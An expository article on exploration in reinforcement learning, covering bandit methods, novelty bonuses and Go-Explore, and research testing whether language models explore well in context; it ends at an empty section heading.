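# Exploration and agency in AI systems trained on prediction

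## What does it mean to explore a state space, and how does an agent get stuck?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the results. Exploration means acting to gain information about the environment while giving up some immediate reward. A robot that opens an unfamiliar door is exploring, and so is a program that presses an unknown key in a video game to find out what it does. Researchers have studied exploration mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In recent years engineers have also used language models as agents. These models learned to predict the next piece of text from a large body of text, and they now operate browsers, run programs and play games without being told the rules. Researchers disagree about whether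 training on prediction can produce exploration that serves a goal.

### The vocabulary, on a small maze

A program, the agent, moves a marker one step at a time through a four-by-four maze with walls between some squares and an exit in one corner. The *state* is the square the marker is on. The *actions* are moves north, south, east and west, and a move into a wall leaves the marker where it was. The *state space* is the set of situations the agent can be in, together with the moves that lead from one to another, so a map of this maze shows its state space. The agent may not see the state. If its *observation* at each step covers only the walls around the marker, two dead ends that open to the north look the same, and the agent can tell them apart only by remembering its route.

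*Reward* is a number that arrives after each move and defines success. Suppose that every move costs 1 point and that reaching the exit pays 10. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed; "keep a hand on the left wall" is one. The *value* of a square is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and it depends on the policy. From a square two moves from the exit, a policy that heads straight out collects 10 − 2 = 8 points, while a policy that takes a six-move detour collects 4. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, write the value of state s under policy π as

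V(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_τ ], starting from s and following π,

where E stands for the average over chance events and τ is the moment at which the episode (one run from start to finish) ends.

A *world model* predicts the result of an action. In the maze, it might predict that moving east from the top left square leads to a wall. An agent can act with only a policy, but without a world model it can't try out a route in advance by predicting where it leads.

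### Search and exploration

If the program has a floor plan, finding the exit is a *search* problem. It can trace a route from any square, abandon it, and start again from another square without moving the marker, using only computation. Chess and Go are also search problems because the rules of the game supply the model directly, as *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) points out. Without a floor plan, the program has to find the walls by moving the marker into them.

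*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) distinguishes between reversible and irreversible access. Access to a known model is reversible, so the agent can query any state and action in any order and plan from the same state repeatedly. When the agent acts in the environment itself, access is irreversible. It cannot undo an action and can only continue from the state that action led to.

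In practice, an agent can combine learning and search by learning a model from its own experience and then searching inside that model. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and most of the field call this approach model-based. A problem can still be large when the rules are known. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) cites the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character collects keys and avoids traps across many rooms. A strong search method that could simulate any line of play in the game's emulator scored 0 because the state space was too large to cover.

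### Exploration against exploitation

In the simplest setting where getting information can mean giving up reward, a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the standard version, in which the agent picks one arm in each of T rounds and receives a reward from a distribution that is fixed for that arm and unknown to the agent. The agent doesn't learn what the other arms would have paid.

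Suppose an agent has 1,000 rounds to choose between two arms. Arm A gives 1 point 50% of the time, and arm B gives 1 point 60% of the time. The agent tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. If A gives a point on its first try and B does not, the agent will never choose B again, because B's average stays at zero and A's stays above zero. This has a one in five chance of happening. Choosing what looks best on current information is called *exploitation*, and an agent that only exploits can keep choosing the worse option indefinitely.

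*Regret* measures the damage. It is the total reward lost compared with always having taken the best action:

R(T) = μ* · T − [ μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T) ],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. An agent stuck on A from the start loses 0.1 points a round, or 100 in all. An agent that alternates between the arms to the end loses 50.

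Suppose the agent tests each arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the one that did better. With 10 pulls each, it commits to the wrong arm about a third of the time, and its expected regret is about 33. With 100 pulls each, the error rate drops to roughly 8% and the regret to about 16. With 400 pulls each, it almost never errs, yet its regret is about 40, nearly all of which comes from testing an arm it had good reason to abandon much earlier. The best amount of testing depends on the gap between the arms, which the agent does not know.

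### Twenty right moves in a row

After pulling a slot machine, a gambler faces the same machines as before. In a state space, an action also determines what the agent can try next, which makes exploration far harder. The standard example is a chain of states where the agent has two possible moves at each state. One takes it a step along the chain and the other returns it to the start, and it gets a reward only after 20 forward steps in a row.

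An agent that doesn't know which moves are right chooses at random. Its chance of making 20 right moves in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million attempts on average. This takes about two million moves, since most attempts end on the first or second move. An attempt that fails on the last move earns zero, the same as one that fails on the first, so an agent that adjusts only to reward learns nothing from its failures. Each further link doubles the expected number of attempts, which reaches about 1.1 quadrillion at 50 links. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) derives this exponential growth for a version in which a wrong move ends the episode.

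Osband and colleagues describe a harder case. In their "deep-sea" grid, a boat sinks one row with each move as it goes left or right, and it reaches the chest in the far corner only by going right every time. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb, so its expected value before it is opened is zero, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. An agent that only exploits what it already knows therefore steers away from the chest and never learns what is in it.

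Yet the task is easy for an agent that records which move failed at each link and takes the other one next time. It would make at most 20 mistakes; on average it would make 10 and get through on about its eleventh attempt. Random action needs about a million attempts, and the whole difference comes from keeping a record and heading for the part of the chain the agent has not yet seen. General-purpose methods can recover much of that advantage. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents one that solved a 17-link chain within 5,000 episodes, where random action would need about 131,000.

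The chain is a worst case, in which prior knowledge does not help. If the right move is the same at every link, a neural network generalises from a few links to "always take action two" and solves the whole chain, as *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) explains. Researchers therefore draw the right move at random for each link, a precaution that *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) still takes. Most environments outside the laboratory have the regularities that this precaution removes. A person who sees a key on one ledge and a locked door on another uses prior knowledge instead of acting at random.

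Rewards in real games can be sparse. Montezuma's Revenge, for example, requires precise sequences of hundreds of actions between one reward and the next. Ecoffet and colleagues report that the classic learning algorithms scored 2,500 points or fewer and failed to finish the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames of play.

### Four ways of getting stuck

An exploring agent can fail in at least four ways.

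- It never meets a reward. After 100,000 random attempts at the 20-move chain, an agent still has a 91% chance of having seen nothing but zeros.
- It settles on a mediocre option. In a corridor of 100 states that *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as a test, the near end pays 0.001 and the far end pays 1, and an agent that starts beside the near end and follows reward alone stays there.
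- It loops. In the Atari game Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues note, learning algorithms ended up standing still or moving back and forth near the start.
- It loses the way back to unexplored places. An agent halfway through one maze wanders into a second, finishes it, and never again reaches the point where it left off in the first.

An agent can both struggle to find rewards and settle for a poor strategy. The game Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions carry small penalties. An agent may therefore settle for pacing near the start, because a score of zero is better than nearly everything else it has tried. Researchers call rewards *deceptive* when they lead an agent away from the goal like this. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that must find survivors in a disaster area while avoiding damage to itself. Early on, moving around results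 in far more damage than survivors found, so the robot learns to stay where it is.

An agent can lose the way back to unexplored areas even when its algorithm is designed to handle sparse reward. Many such algorithms add an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the agent gives itself for novelty or surprise, which runs out as places become familiar. Suppose the agent has used up the bonus in the first half of the west maze when a random move takes it into the east maze, where the bonus is still available. After it finishes exploring the east maze, the second half of the west maze is still novel, but the path there no longer earns a bonus, and the network may have overwritten what it learned about following that path. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *detachment*.

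They pair it with *derailment*, in which the agent heads back but its own random moves take it off the path. An agent that replaces one move in twenty with a wrong one completes a 100-move route without error about once in 170 tries. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes the two problems as forgetting how to reach earlier states and failing to return to a state before exploring from it. Both papers offer them as a hypothesis about why novelty bonuses had fallen short. The method built to avoid both problems scored far higher, which supports the hypothesis. But the method also had the advantage of being able to reset the simulator to a saved position, which few real environments allow.

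### Predicting text and acting in the world

A language model begins with none of this. Its *pretraining* uses existing text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can write. Software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

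Reinforcement learning differs from pretraining in its feedback and in where its data come from. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the agent isn't given pairs of inputs and correct outputs. After a move in the maze, it receives the reward for that move but isn't told which move would have been best. Its policy also determines which squares it sees next, so a poor policy produces poor training data. In pretraining, the model's mistakes don't affect which passage it receives next.

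On its own, a pretrained model only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, which is software that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. In the maze, a harness would describe the walls around the marker in words, read the model's reply for a direction, move the marker, and add the result to the text for the next step. The model's weights do not change during the walk, so it can learn about this particular maze only *in context*, from the text in front of it. The *context window* limits how much text it can take in at once. If each step takes up 50 tokens, a walk of 1,000 moves fills 50,000. With a window of 32,000 tokens, unless the harness kept notes, the model would lose more than a third of that walk and could not tell a dead end that had dropped out of the window from a corridor it had never tried.

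A larger window does not remove a deeper difficulty, which is that pretraining scores a predictor on how well it matches existing data, whereas an explorer has to act to produce new data. Suppose that in a thousand written records of walks through the maze, no one turned into the east corridor. A good predictor of those records gives the turn a probability close to zero, and its score does not suffer for ignoring what may lie beyond, even though an explorer would have the most to learn there. But human writing also includes laboratory notebooks, accounts of debugging, and stories of people lost in caves, and a model that predicts these well must have learned something about how people look for what they do not know. A model could achieve low prediction error on such text by learning a rule for exploring new places, or equally by learning to write text that sounds like exploration.

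## Which methods keep a learning agent exploring?

Pretraining gives a model human records of exploration to imitate. An agent that learns by reinforcement alone has no such records, so its designers have to build exploration into the rule that picks its actions or into the reward.

### Random moves

In the simplest method, *ε-greedy*, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows that this wastes exploration on actions that are almost certainly worse. Suppose an agent has pulled slot machines A and B a thousand times each, winning 600 times on A and 400 times on B, and has pulled machine C five times, winning twice. B is almost certainly worse than A, but C could still turn out to be better. When the agent picks at random, it is nevertheless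 as likely to pick B as C.

An agent with a fixed ε also never stops wasting pulls. With two arms that pay 50% and 60% of the time and ε at 0.1, random pulls land on the worse arm in one round out of twenty, and the agent loses 5,000 points over a million rounds. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if ε shrinks as evidence comes in. But the designer must supply a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best, which is roughly what the agent is exploring to find out. In the paper's experiments, the shrinking version usually beat the other methods when it was well tuned, but it got worse quickly when it wasn't.

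On the 20-link chain, an ε-greedy agent does no better than chance because it has no reward to guide it until it reaches the end. Osband and colleagues call such methods *dithering* and note that in 2017 dithering was the most widely used form of exploration, mainly because better methods required too much computation.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent treats each option as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. If the option really is that good, the agent collects the reward. If it isn't, the agent finds out, and its estimate falls. Auer and colleagues turned this into a short rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"). The agent pulls every arm once, and from then on it pulls the arm with the highest score:

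score = estimated mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of pulls so far across all arms, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term measures how far the true mean could plausibly be above the estimate.

Suppose an agent has pulled the first arm ten times and the second arm twice, and their means are 0.6 and 0.5.

- First arm: 0.6 + √(2 × 2.485 / 10) = 0.6 + 0.705, or about 1.30.
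- Second arm: 0.5 + √(2 × 2.485 / 2) = 0.5 + 1.576, or about 2.08.

The agent pulls the second arm, although it looks worse on average. If that arm's mean stays near 0.5, its score drops below the first arm's after about six more pulls, and the agent goes back to the first. The agent still returns to the second arm, at longer and longer intervals, because the score of an unpulled arm rises slowly with the logarithm of t.

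For two arms whose means differ by Δ, Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T pulls is at most

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ.

With Δ = 0.1 and a million pulls, this bound is about 1,106 points, against 5,000 for the ε-greedy agent above and 100,000 for an agent stuck on the worse arm. Over a thousand pulls, the same formula gives 553, which is uninformative because an agent that always chose the worse arm would lose only 100. The bound falls below the worst possible loss only after roughly 7,100 pulls. Still, Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no method's regret can grow more slowly than logarithmically.

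In a state space, the agent has to apply the same idea to whole routes instead of single steps. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that applies a bandit rule at each step, taking an action only if it expects immediate reward or information. In their deep-sea grid, this agent learns which key means "right" in the first square. After that, the square holds no more information and moving right carries a small penalty, so the agent never goes near the chest. An agent that is optimistic about the whole route assumes the chest holds treasure until it has looked, so it keeps heading there. It learns the best policy within N episodes on a grid with N rows. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for this willingness to accept penalties over several steps to reach a place where the agent can learn something.

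### Posterior sampling

Thompson proposed the other classic method in 1933 for deciding which of two treatments to give in a clinical trial. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what it doesn't know. Before acting, it draws one hypothesis from that distribution and acts as if the hypothesis were true.

For slot machines that either pay or don't, the agent needs only two numbers per machine. Both start at 1, and the agent adds one to the first after a win and one to the second after a loss. The two numbers define a *beta distribution* over the machine's success rate, which narrows as the pulls add up. Before each pull, the agent draws a success rate for every machine from its distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. For the three machines above, the draws for A fall close to 0.6 and those for B close to 0.4, while the draws for C are widely scattered. Russo and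 colleagues calculate that the agent picks A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B practically never. These are also the probabilities that each machine is the best one, given the evidence. The agent explores C because C might be the best machine, and if C keeps losing, the agent plays it less often without needing a preset schedule.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, apply the method to whole environments. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment from its posterior (its probability distribution over environments given the evidence so far), works out the best policy for that environment, and follows it until the episode ends. The agent keeps the same draw throughout the episode because if it drew again at every step, it would set out for the treasure under one hypothesis and turn back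 under the next. In the deep-sea grid, half of the draws before the first visit put treasure in the chest, and in those episodes the agent behaves like the optimistic agent. It therefore needs about 2N episodes, or 40 for the 20-row grid.

That is slower than optimism on this problem, but posterior sampling is often faster on others. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) reports that posterior sampling dramatically outperformed existing optimistic algorithms in simulation. Osband and colleagues argue that well-designed optimistic algorithms should be about as efficient in principle, but that those that combine uncertainties properly across states are often intractable.

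Exact posterior sampling is computationally infeasible for large neural networks. A workable substitute is to add random noise to the agent's past data, fit a value function to the result, and have the agent act greedily on that function for a while. Each fitted function is a plausible guess about where the reward lies. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied a related idea to deep networks and reported faster learning on most Atari games.

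Theorists still disagree about why posterior sampling does so well for such a simple rule. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that neither posterior sampling nor the UCB family is derived from a standard optimisation principle such as dynamic programming, and it tries to identify what posterior sampling optimises. People use posterior sampling anyway, and researchers have since trained sequence predictors to imitate it.

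### What the guarantees assume

The 2013 algorithm came with a proof that its expected regret is at most of the order of

H · S · √(A · T),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps taken. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism* improves this to H · √(S · A · T). The square root of T is the encouraging part. Total regret keeps growing, but the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, halving each time the agent plays four times as long.

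The improved bound is of little use when the number of states, S, is large. If an agent can lose at most one point per step, the bound is informative only once T exceeds about H² · S · A. For the four-by-four maze, with 16 squares, four moves and episodes of 20 steps, that is 25,600 steps. If the agent instead sees a screen of 30 black-or-white pixels and treats every picture as a separate state, there are more than a billion states, and the threshold rises to about 1.7 trillion steps. An Atari screen has tens of thousands of pixels in many colours, so the threshold would be far higher.

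These guarantees assume that there are few enough states for the agent to visit each one repeatedly, and usually that the agent can see which state it is in. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) still deals mostly with finite, fully visible states and covers infinite state spaces in a separate chapter. The bounds for posterior sampling also hold only on average over environments drawn from the designer's prior, so an agent may do much worse than the bound in an environment that was very unlikely under that prior.

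An agent that takes pixels as input almost never sees the same state twice, so it needs a way to recognize when a new state resembles one it has already seen.

### Counting places that never repeat

Practical methods for large state spaces mostly rely on intrinsic reward. With few states, the designer can count visits and give a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. If each state were a screen image, nearly every count would be zero or one.

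*Pseudo-counts* get round this with a density model, a model that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. The designer checks how much the probability of a screen rises after the model trains on it once more. If the screen had really appeared N times among n, its probability would go from N/n to (N+1)/(n+1). Writing ρ for the probability before and ρ′ for the probability after, and solving for N, gives

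N = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen raises the model's probability for it from 1% to 1.9%, the pseudo-count is about 1, as though the agent had seen that screen once before. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. Screens that resemble familiar ones therefore get high counts even if the agent has never seen exactly those pixels. Bellemare and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, and Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent using it reached 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

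The method depends on what counts as similar, and the density model determines that without reference to the task. Osband and colleagues object that the method works well only where the model's measure of similarity happens to suit the goal. Even so, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same modern learning algorithm and found that pseudo-counts matched the newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. Every method also beat its originally published score, so some of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning algorithms.

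### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another bonus rewards surprise. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation and receives the prediction error as intrinsic reward, so it seeks out situations the model has not yet learned to predict. Engineers have since added similar bonuses to language model training.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck, as in a thought experiment known as the *noisy TV*. If the maze contains a television showing static, no model can predict the next frame, so the error never falls and the agent stays in front of the screen for good. Burda and colleagues list several possible causes of high prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, which is the only cause on the list that is a reason to explore. Alternatively, the outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too weak to fit the pattern,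 or training may have failed to find a good fit.

An agent can get stuck on unpredictable events even without a television. The team trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for errors in predicting what comes next, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the agent's last move at random, a standard precaution against memorised play. No model could therefore predict which room the agent would enter next when it was near a doorway, so the agent kept earning the bonus there. It averaged 400 points, far below the 2,497 that the same learning algorithm reached without a bonus.

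*Random network distillation* (RND), the method Burda and colleagues propose, uses two neural networks to change what the agent has to predict. The first has random weights that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning but are always the same for the same screen. The second network trains on the screens the agent visits, learning to reproduce the first one's output, and its remaining error is the bonus. The error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones. Because the correct output depends only on the current screen, the error soon falls as both rooms become familiar, even though the doorway still leads to one of them at random.

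With RND, the same algorithm averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753. The best agents often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Even without the game's own reward, agents trained on the bonus found more than half of the rooms, because picking up a key and opening a door lead to new screens.

In the same experiments, RND found no positive reward on Pitfall. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get began jumping back and forth over a rolling skull, possibly because such dangerous moments stay rare in an agent's experience and so keep earning the exploration bonus. The last room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once, so the agent has to save keys for that room by passing easier doors that would give an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too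 small to make the agent do this except by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles the consequences of short-term decisions but cannot coordinate decisions over a long stretch of play.

RND also does not fully solve the noisy-TV problem. Each burst of static is a new image, so the second network must train on a great deal of static before its error falls. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the effect in Mountain Car, a small control task, by adding an action that replaces the observation with random numbers. RND's coverage of the state space fell from 45.5% to 28%. They describe robust exploration under noise as still an open problem.

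They propose rewarding *learning progress*. A second model estimates what the predictor's error was before its latest update, and the agent's reward is that estimate minus the current error. The agent gets no reward for watching static, because the error on it is as high after the update as before. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but Burda and colleagues decided against it because it required too much computation. The 2025 work adds a way to estimate the earlier error with little computation and a proof that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

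The results favour learning progress in noisy environments, and less so elsewhere. In the noisy Mountain Car, it covered 67% of the state space, the most of any method. In the clean version, it covered 76.5%, while four other methods covered between 82% and 91%. One of these dropped from 91% to 13% when noise was added. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, learning progress visited the most states under both kinds of noise, but another method visited slightly more without noise. On Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress agent began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. Mountain Car had only five runs per method, so the smaller differences there are weak evidence.

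*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) fixes a different problem with RND, whose bonus tends to be inconsistent across states. It draws the target from a normal distribution for each state, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus should shrink. The calculation assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not true of similar states.

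### When the objective is the trap

All of these bonuses are added to a task reward, and the agent maximises the sum. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied search with no objective. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The conventional method scores each network by how close the robot ends up to the exit, and breeds from the best. That score is misleading in their hard maze, because some dead ends are separated from the exit only by a wall, while the real route first leads away from it.

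Suppose a dead end stops 2 metres short of the exit, and the true path passes through a corner 15 metres from the exit. A robot stuck in the dead end is closer to the exit, so it scores better than one that has found the corner, and selection refines its network and discards the other. More computation only makes the robots reach the dead end more smoothly.

*Novelty search* records where earlier robots ended up and scores a new one by its average distance from the nearest of those end points. The score doesn't include distance to the exit. Once a few robots have reached the dead end, another robot that ends there scores low, and one that reaches the corner 15 metres away scores higher. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search reliably solved the hard maze, while searching for the exit mostly failed.

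The result depends on the maze being closed, because robots that keep ending up somewhere new must then eventually reach the exit. In an open field, there is always another new place to stop, and almost none of these places is the right one. Novelty search also depends on the designers' choice to compare behaviours by the robot's final position. If they had measured how often the robot turned, the search would have selected robots for new turning rates instead.

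### Go back first, then explore

Stanley and Lehman later joined the team that built Go-Explore, which also keeps an archive of places, but stores the way back to each. It is a direct answer to detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising frontier, and derailment, in which its own random moves throw it off the way there. The method repeats a cycle:

1. *Select.* The program picks a place from the archive, favouring places it has seldom visited or that have recently led to discoveries. No place ever has a zero chance.
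2. *Return.* It goes back there without any exploratory moves. In a simulator it can simply reload the saved position.
3. *Explore.* From there it acts at random, for 100 steps in the Atari games. It repeats its previous action 95% of the time, so that it travels instead of jittering on the spot.
4. *Record.* It adds each new place to the archive, along with the moves that led there. If it has found a shorter or higher-scoring way to a known place, it replaces the old one.

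A "place" here is a *cell*, a group of similar screens. In the first version, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each game frame to an 11-by-8-pixel image with eight shades of grey, and put two frames in the same cell if their shrunken images matched.

Suppose an agent in the 20-link chain begins each attempt at the furthest link it has reached and tries one random move. The move is right half the time, so each link takes two attempts on average and the whole chain takes about 40, compared with a million for random action from the start. The agent doesn't need to remember which moves failed. If it instead picks its starting point at random from the archive, it needs about 420 attempts.

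Returning without mistakes matters more as the chain grows. With 100 links, the same procedure takes about 200 attempts if every return move works, but about 6,400 if one in twenty goes wrong, because the agent usually leaves the route before it reaches anywhere new.

A program that explores by reloading saved positions ends up with a list of button presses that works only if the game responds identically each time. A second phase, *robustification*, uses the recorded runs as demonstrations to train a network as a policy. The network practises first from points near the end of a run, then from earlier ones, while the game randomly repeats some of the network's moves. Once trained, it plays from the screen alone, without reloading positions.

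*First return, then explore* reports scores above both the human average and the best earlier results on ten of eleven hard Atari games. On the eleventh, Freeway, its method matched the earlier best, which was already the maximum score. On Pitfall, where no earlier method had scored above zero under the same rules, it averaged 6,954 points, against a human average of 6,463. Its results on Montezuma's Revenge varied very widely.

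| Method on Montezuma's Revenge | Mean score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 | Burda and colleagues |
| No bonus | 2,497 | Burda and colleagues |
| Average human | 4,753 | Burda and colleagues |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | Burda and colleagues |
| Go-Explore with resets, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | *First return, then explore* |
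| Go-Explore with a learned return, hand-made cells | 97,728 | *First return, then explore* |
| Go-Explore with resets, hand-made cells | 1,731,645 | *First return, then explore* |

The highest of these scores exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million. But the rows differ in more than one respect, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the difference came from returning first.

One experiment in the same paper removes part of this doubt. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, with no reward until it succeeded. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them worked 99% of the time. An agent with a count bonus for the same cells found no reward, even with 50 times as many frames. The choice of cells therefore can't explain the difference, though Go-Explore's use of resets still might.

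The version with a learned return does not use resets. It trains a *goal-conditioned policy*, a network that takes a target cell as part of its input, to follow the best known sequence of cells leading there. This takes extra moves, since the agent has to travel back every time, but the agent can also use the policy to explore. Once it has learned to get past an obstacle, it can get past similar ones elsewhere. Exploring with the policy eventually uncovered more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions. This version scored 97,728 points, which is strong evidence that resets were not the only reason the method worked.

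These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the cells. With resets available, the agent scored about 40 times as high using hand-made cells, which recorded the character's room, position, keys and level, as it did using shrunken screens. The people who chose those features already knew that rooms and keys matter in this game. In an environment that nobody has seen before, the agent would have to discover for itself which differences between situations are worth remembering.

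## Do language models explore when they are only prompted to?

A language model starts in a new environment with knowledge that Go-Explore lacked. It has learned from human writing that keys open doors and that it helps to tell rooms apart, and it can reproduce textbook advice on when to try something new. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether this knowledge is enough for the model to explore well when it can learn about its task only in context.

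### Five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a point 60% of the time, and each of the other four gave a point 40% of the time. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. For comparison, the team also ran UCB, Thompson sampling (another name for posterior sampling) and a greedy agent, which only exploits.

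In five of ten runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button during the last 50 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a *suffix failure*. The greedy agent failed this way in 48% of its runs, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%. More rounds do not help an agent in this state. In a set of 500-round runs, GPT-4 had a suffix failure more than 60% of the time.

The problem did not show in total reward over the shorter runs. GPT-4's median reward over 100 rounds was higher than UCB's, because when GPT-4 found the best button early, it kept pressing it while UCB was still testing others. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4's average reward fell clearly behind UCB's. GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling did, so its choices were not simply greedy either.

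The team also asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button and had software draw the next press from those probabilities. The suffix failures disappeared, but GPT-4 kept spreading its presses over all five buttons. In 100 rounds, even the least-pressed button got about 8 presses, compared with about 4 under UCB. In runs of 200 rounds, the algorithms gradually stopped pressing the bad buttons, but GPT-4 did not. In this *uniform-like failure*, the agent collects the evidence it needs but doesn't use it, so it keeps losing reward at the same rate.

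Only one GPT-4 configuration avoided both failures. Its prompt included a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, and two requests to reason step by step. A separate program also replaced the raw list of past rounds with a summary of how often GPT-4 had pressed each button and the button's average reward. None of this configuration's ten runs ended in a suffix failure, compared with three in ten when the prompt included only one request to reason step by step.

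A configuration that fails in a quarter of runs would still have no failures in ten runs about 6% of the time, so the team repeated the successful configuration 40 times over 200 rounds. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs, compared with 12% with the raw list. That is about one run versus five, which is only modest evidence that the summary helps. In the typical run, the raw-list version earned more.

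The summary is also easy to write for five buttons because it needs only ten numbers. In a maze or on a computer desktop, somebody has to decide what to count, just as the designers of Go-Explore had to decide which screens belonged to the same cell. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their fix may not carry over to such settings.

### Reading the record and proposing what to try

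An agent can lose at the five buttons because it never tries the right one, or because it misreads the results it already has. Harris and Slivkins (2025) test these two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* To test how well a model reads results, they give it a finished record of presses and rewards for five buttons and ask which to press next. The right answer is the button with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, and did worse with longer records, so mistakes in working out the averages probably explain some of the apparent failures to explore in 2024. GPT-5-mini answered all of these puzzles correctly.

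In a harder version, the best button depends on numbers shown on a screen, and the model has to work out the relationship from noisy past results. The GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none matched linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. That comparison favours regression, because the rewards followed a straight line. Harris and Slivkins then wrote a version in words, in which the model sees the items in a room and chooses an action such as eating the food or leaving, and the rewards are not linear. Regression picked the best action 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did worse, whatever summaries the researchers gave them.

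Access to a Python interpreter let GPT-4 overtake GPT-5.2 in the numerical version, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without the interpreter.

The models did much better at proposing things to try. Harris and Slivkins asked a model to pick ten films for a user from a list of 1,682, then had UCB1 spend 1,000 rounds finding out which of the ten that user liked. Each round gave a rating from 0 to 1, so the highest possible total was 1,000. The ten films chosen by Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 735 on average, and ten random films scored 570. In a second task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper and proposed five titles, which scored higher the closer they were in meaning to the real one. Across six fields of physics, its titles averaged between 0.68 and 0.83. Real titles of other papers, picked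 by software for similarity to the abstract, averaged between 0.39 and 0.52.

These results show less about exploration than they may seem to. Pretraining teaches a model to produce titles close to the real one, and films that people tend to like can also be predicted from text. The model made its proposals before it had any feedback, and UCB1 did all the testing.

A good first guess still helps a lot when there are too many options to test. In the game Little Alchemy 2, players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compares models with 29,493 human players of the game. It counts 259,560 possible combinations, of which only 3,452 produce anything. Random pairing would succeed about once in 75 tries. A player who knows what the elements are in real life can skip most of the useless pairs.

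### Options with misleading names

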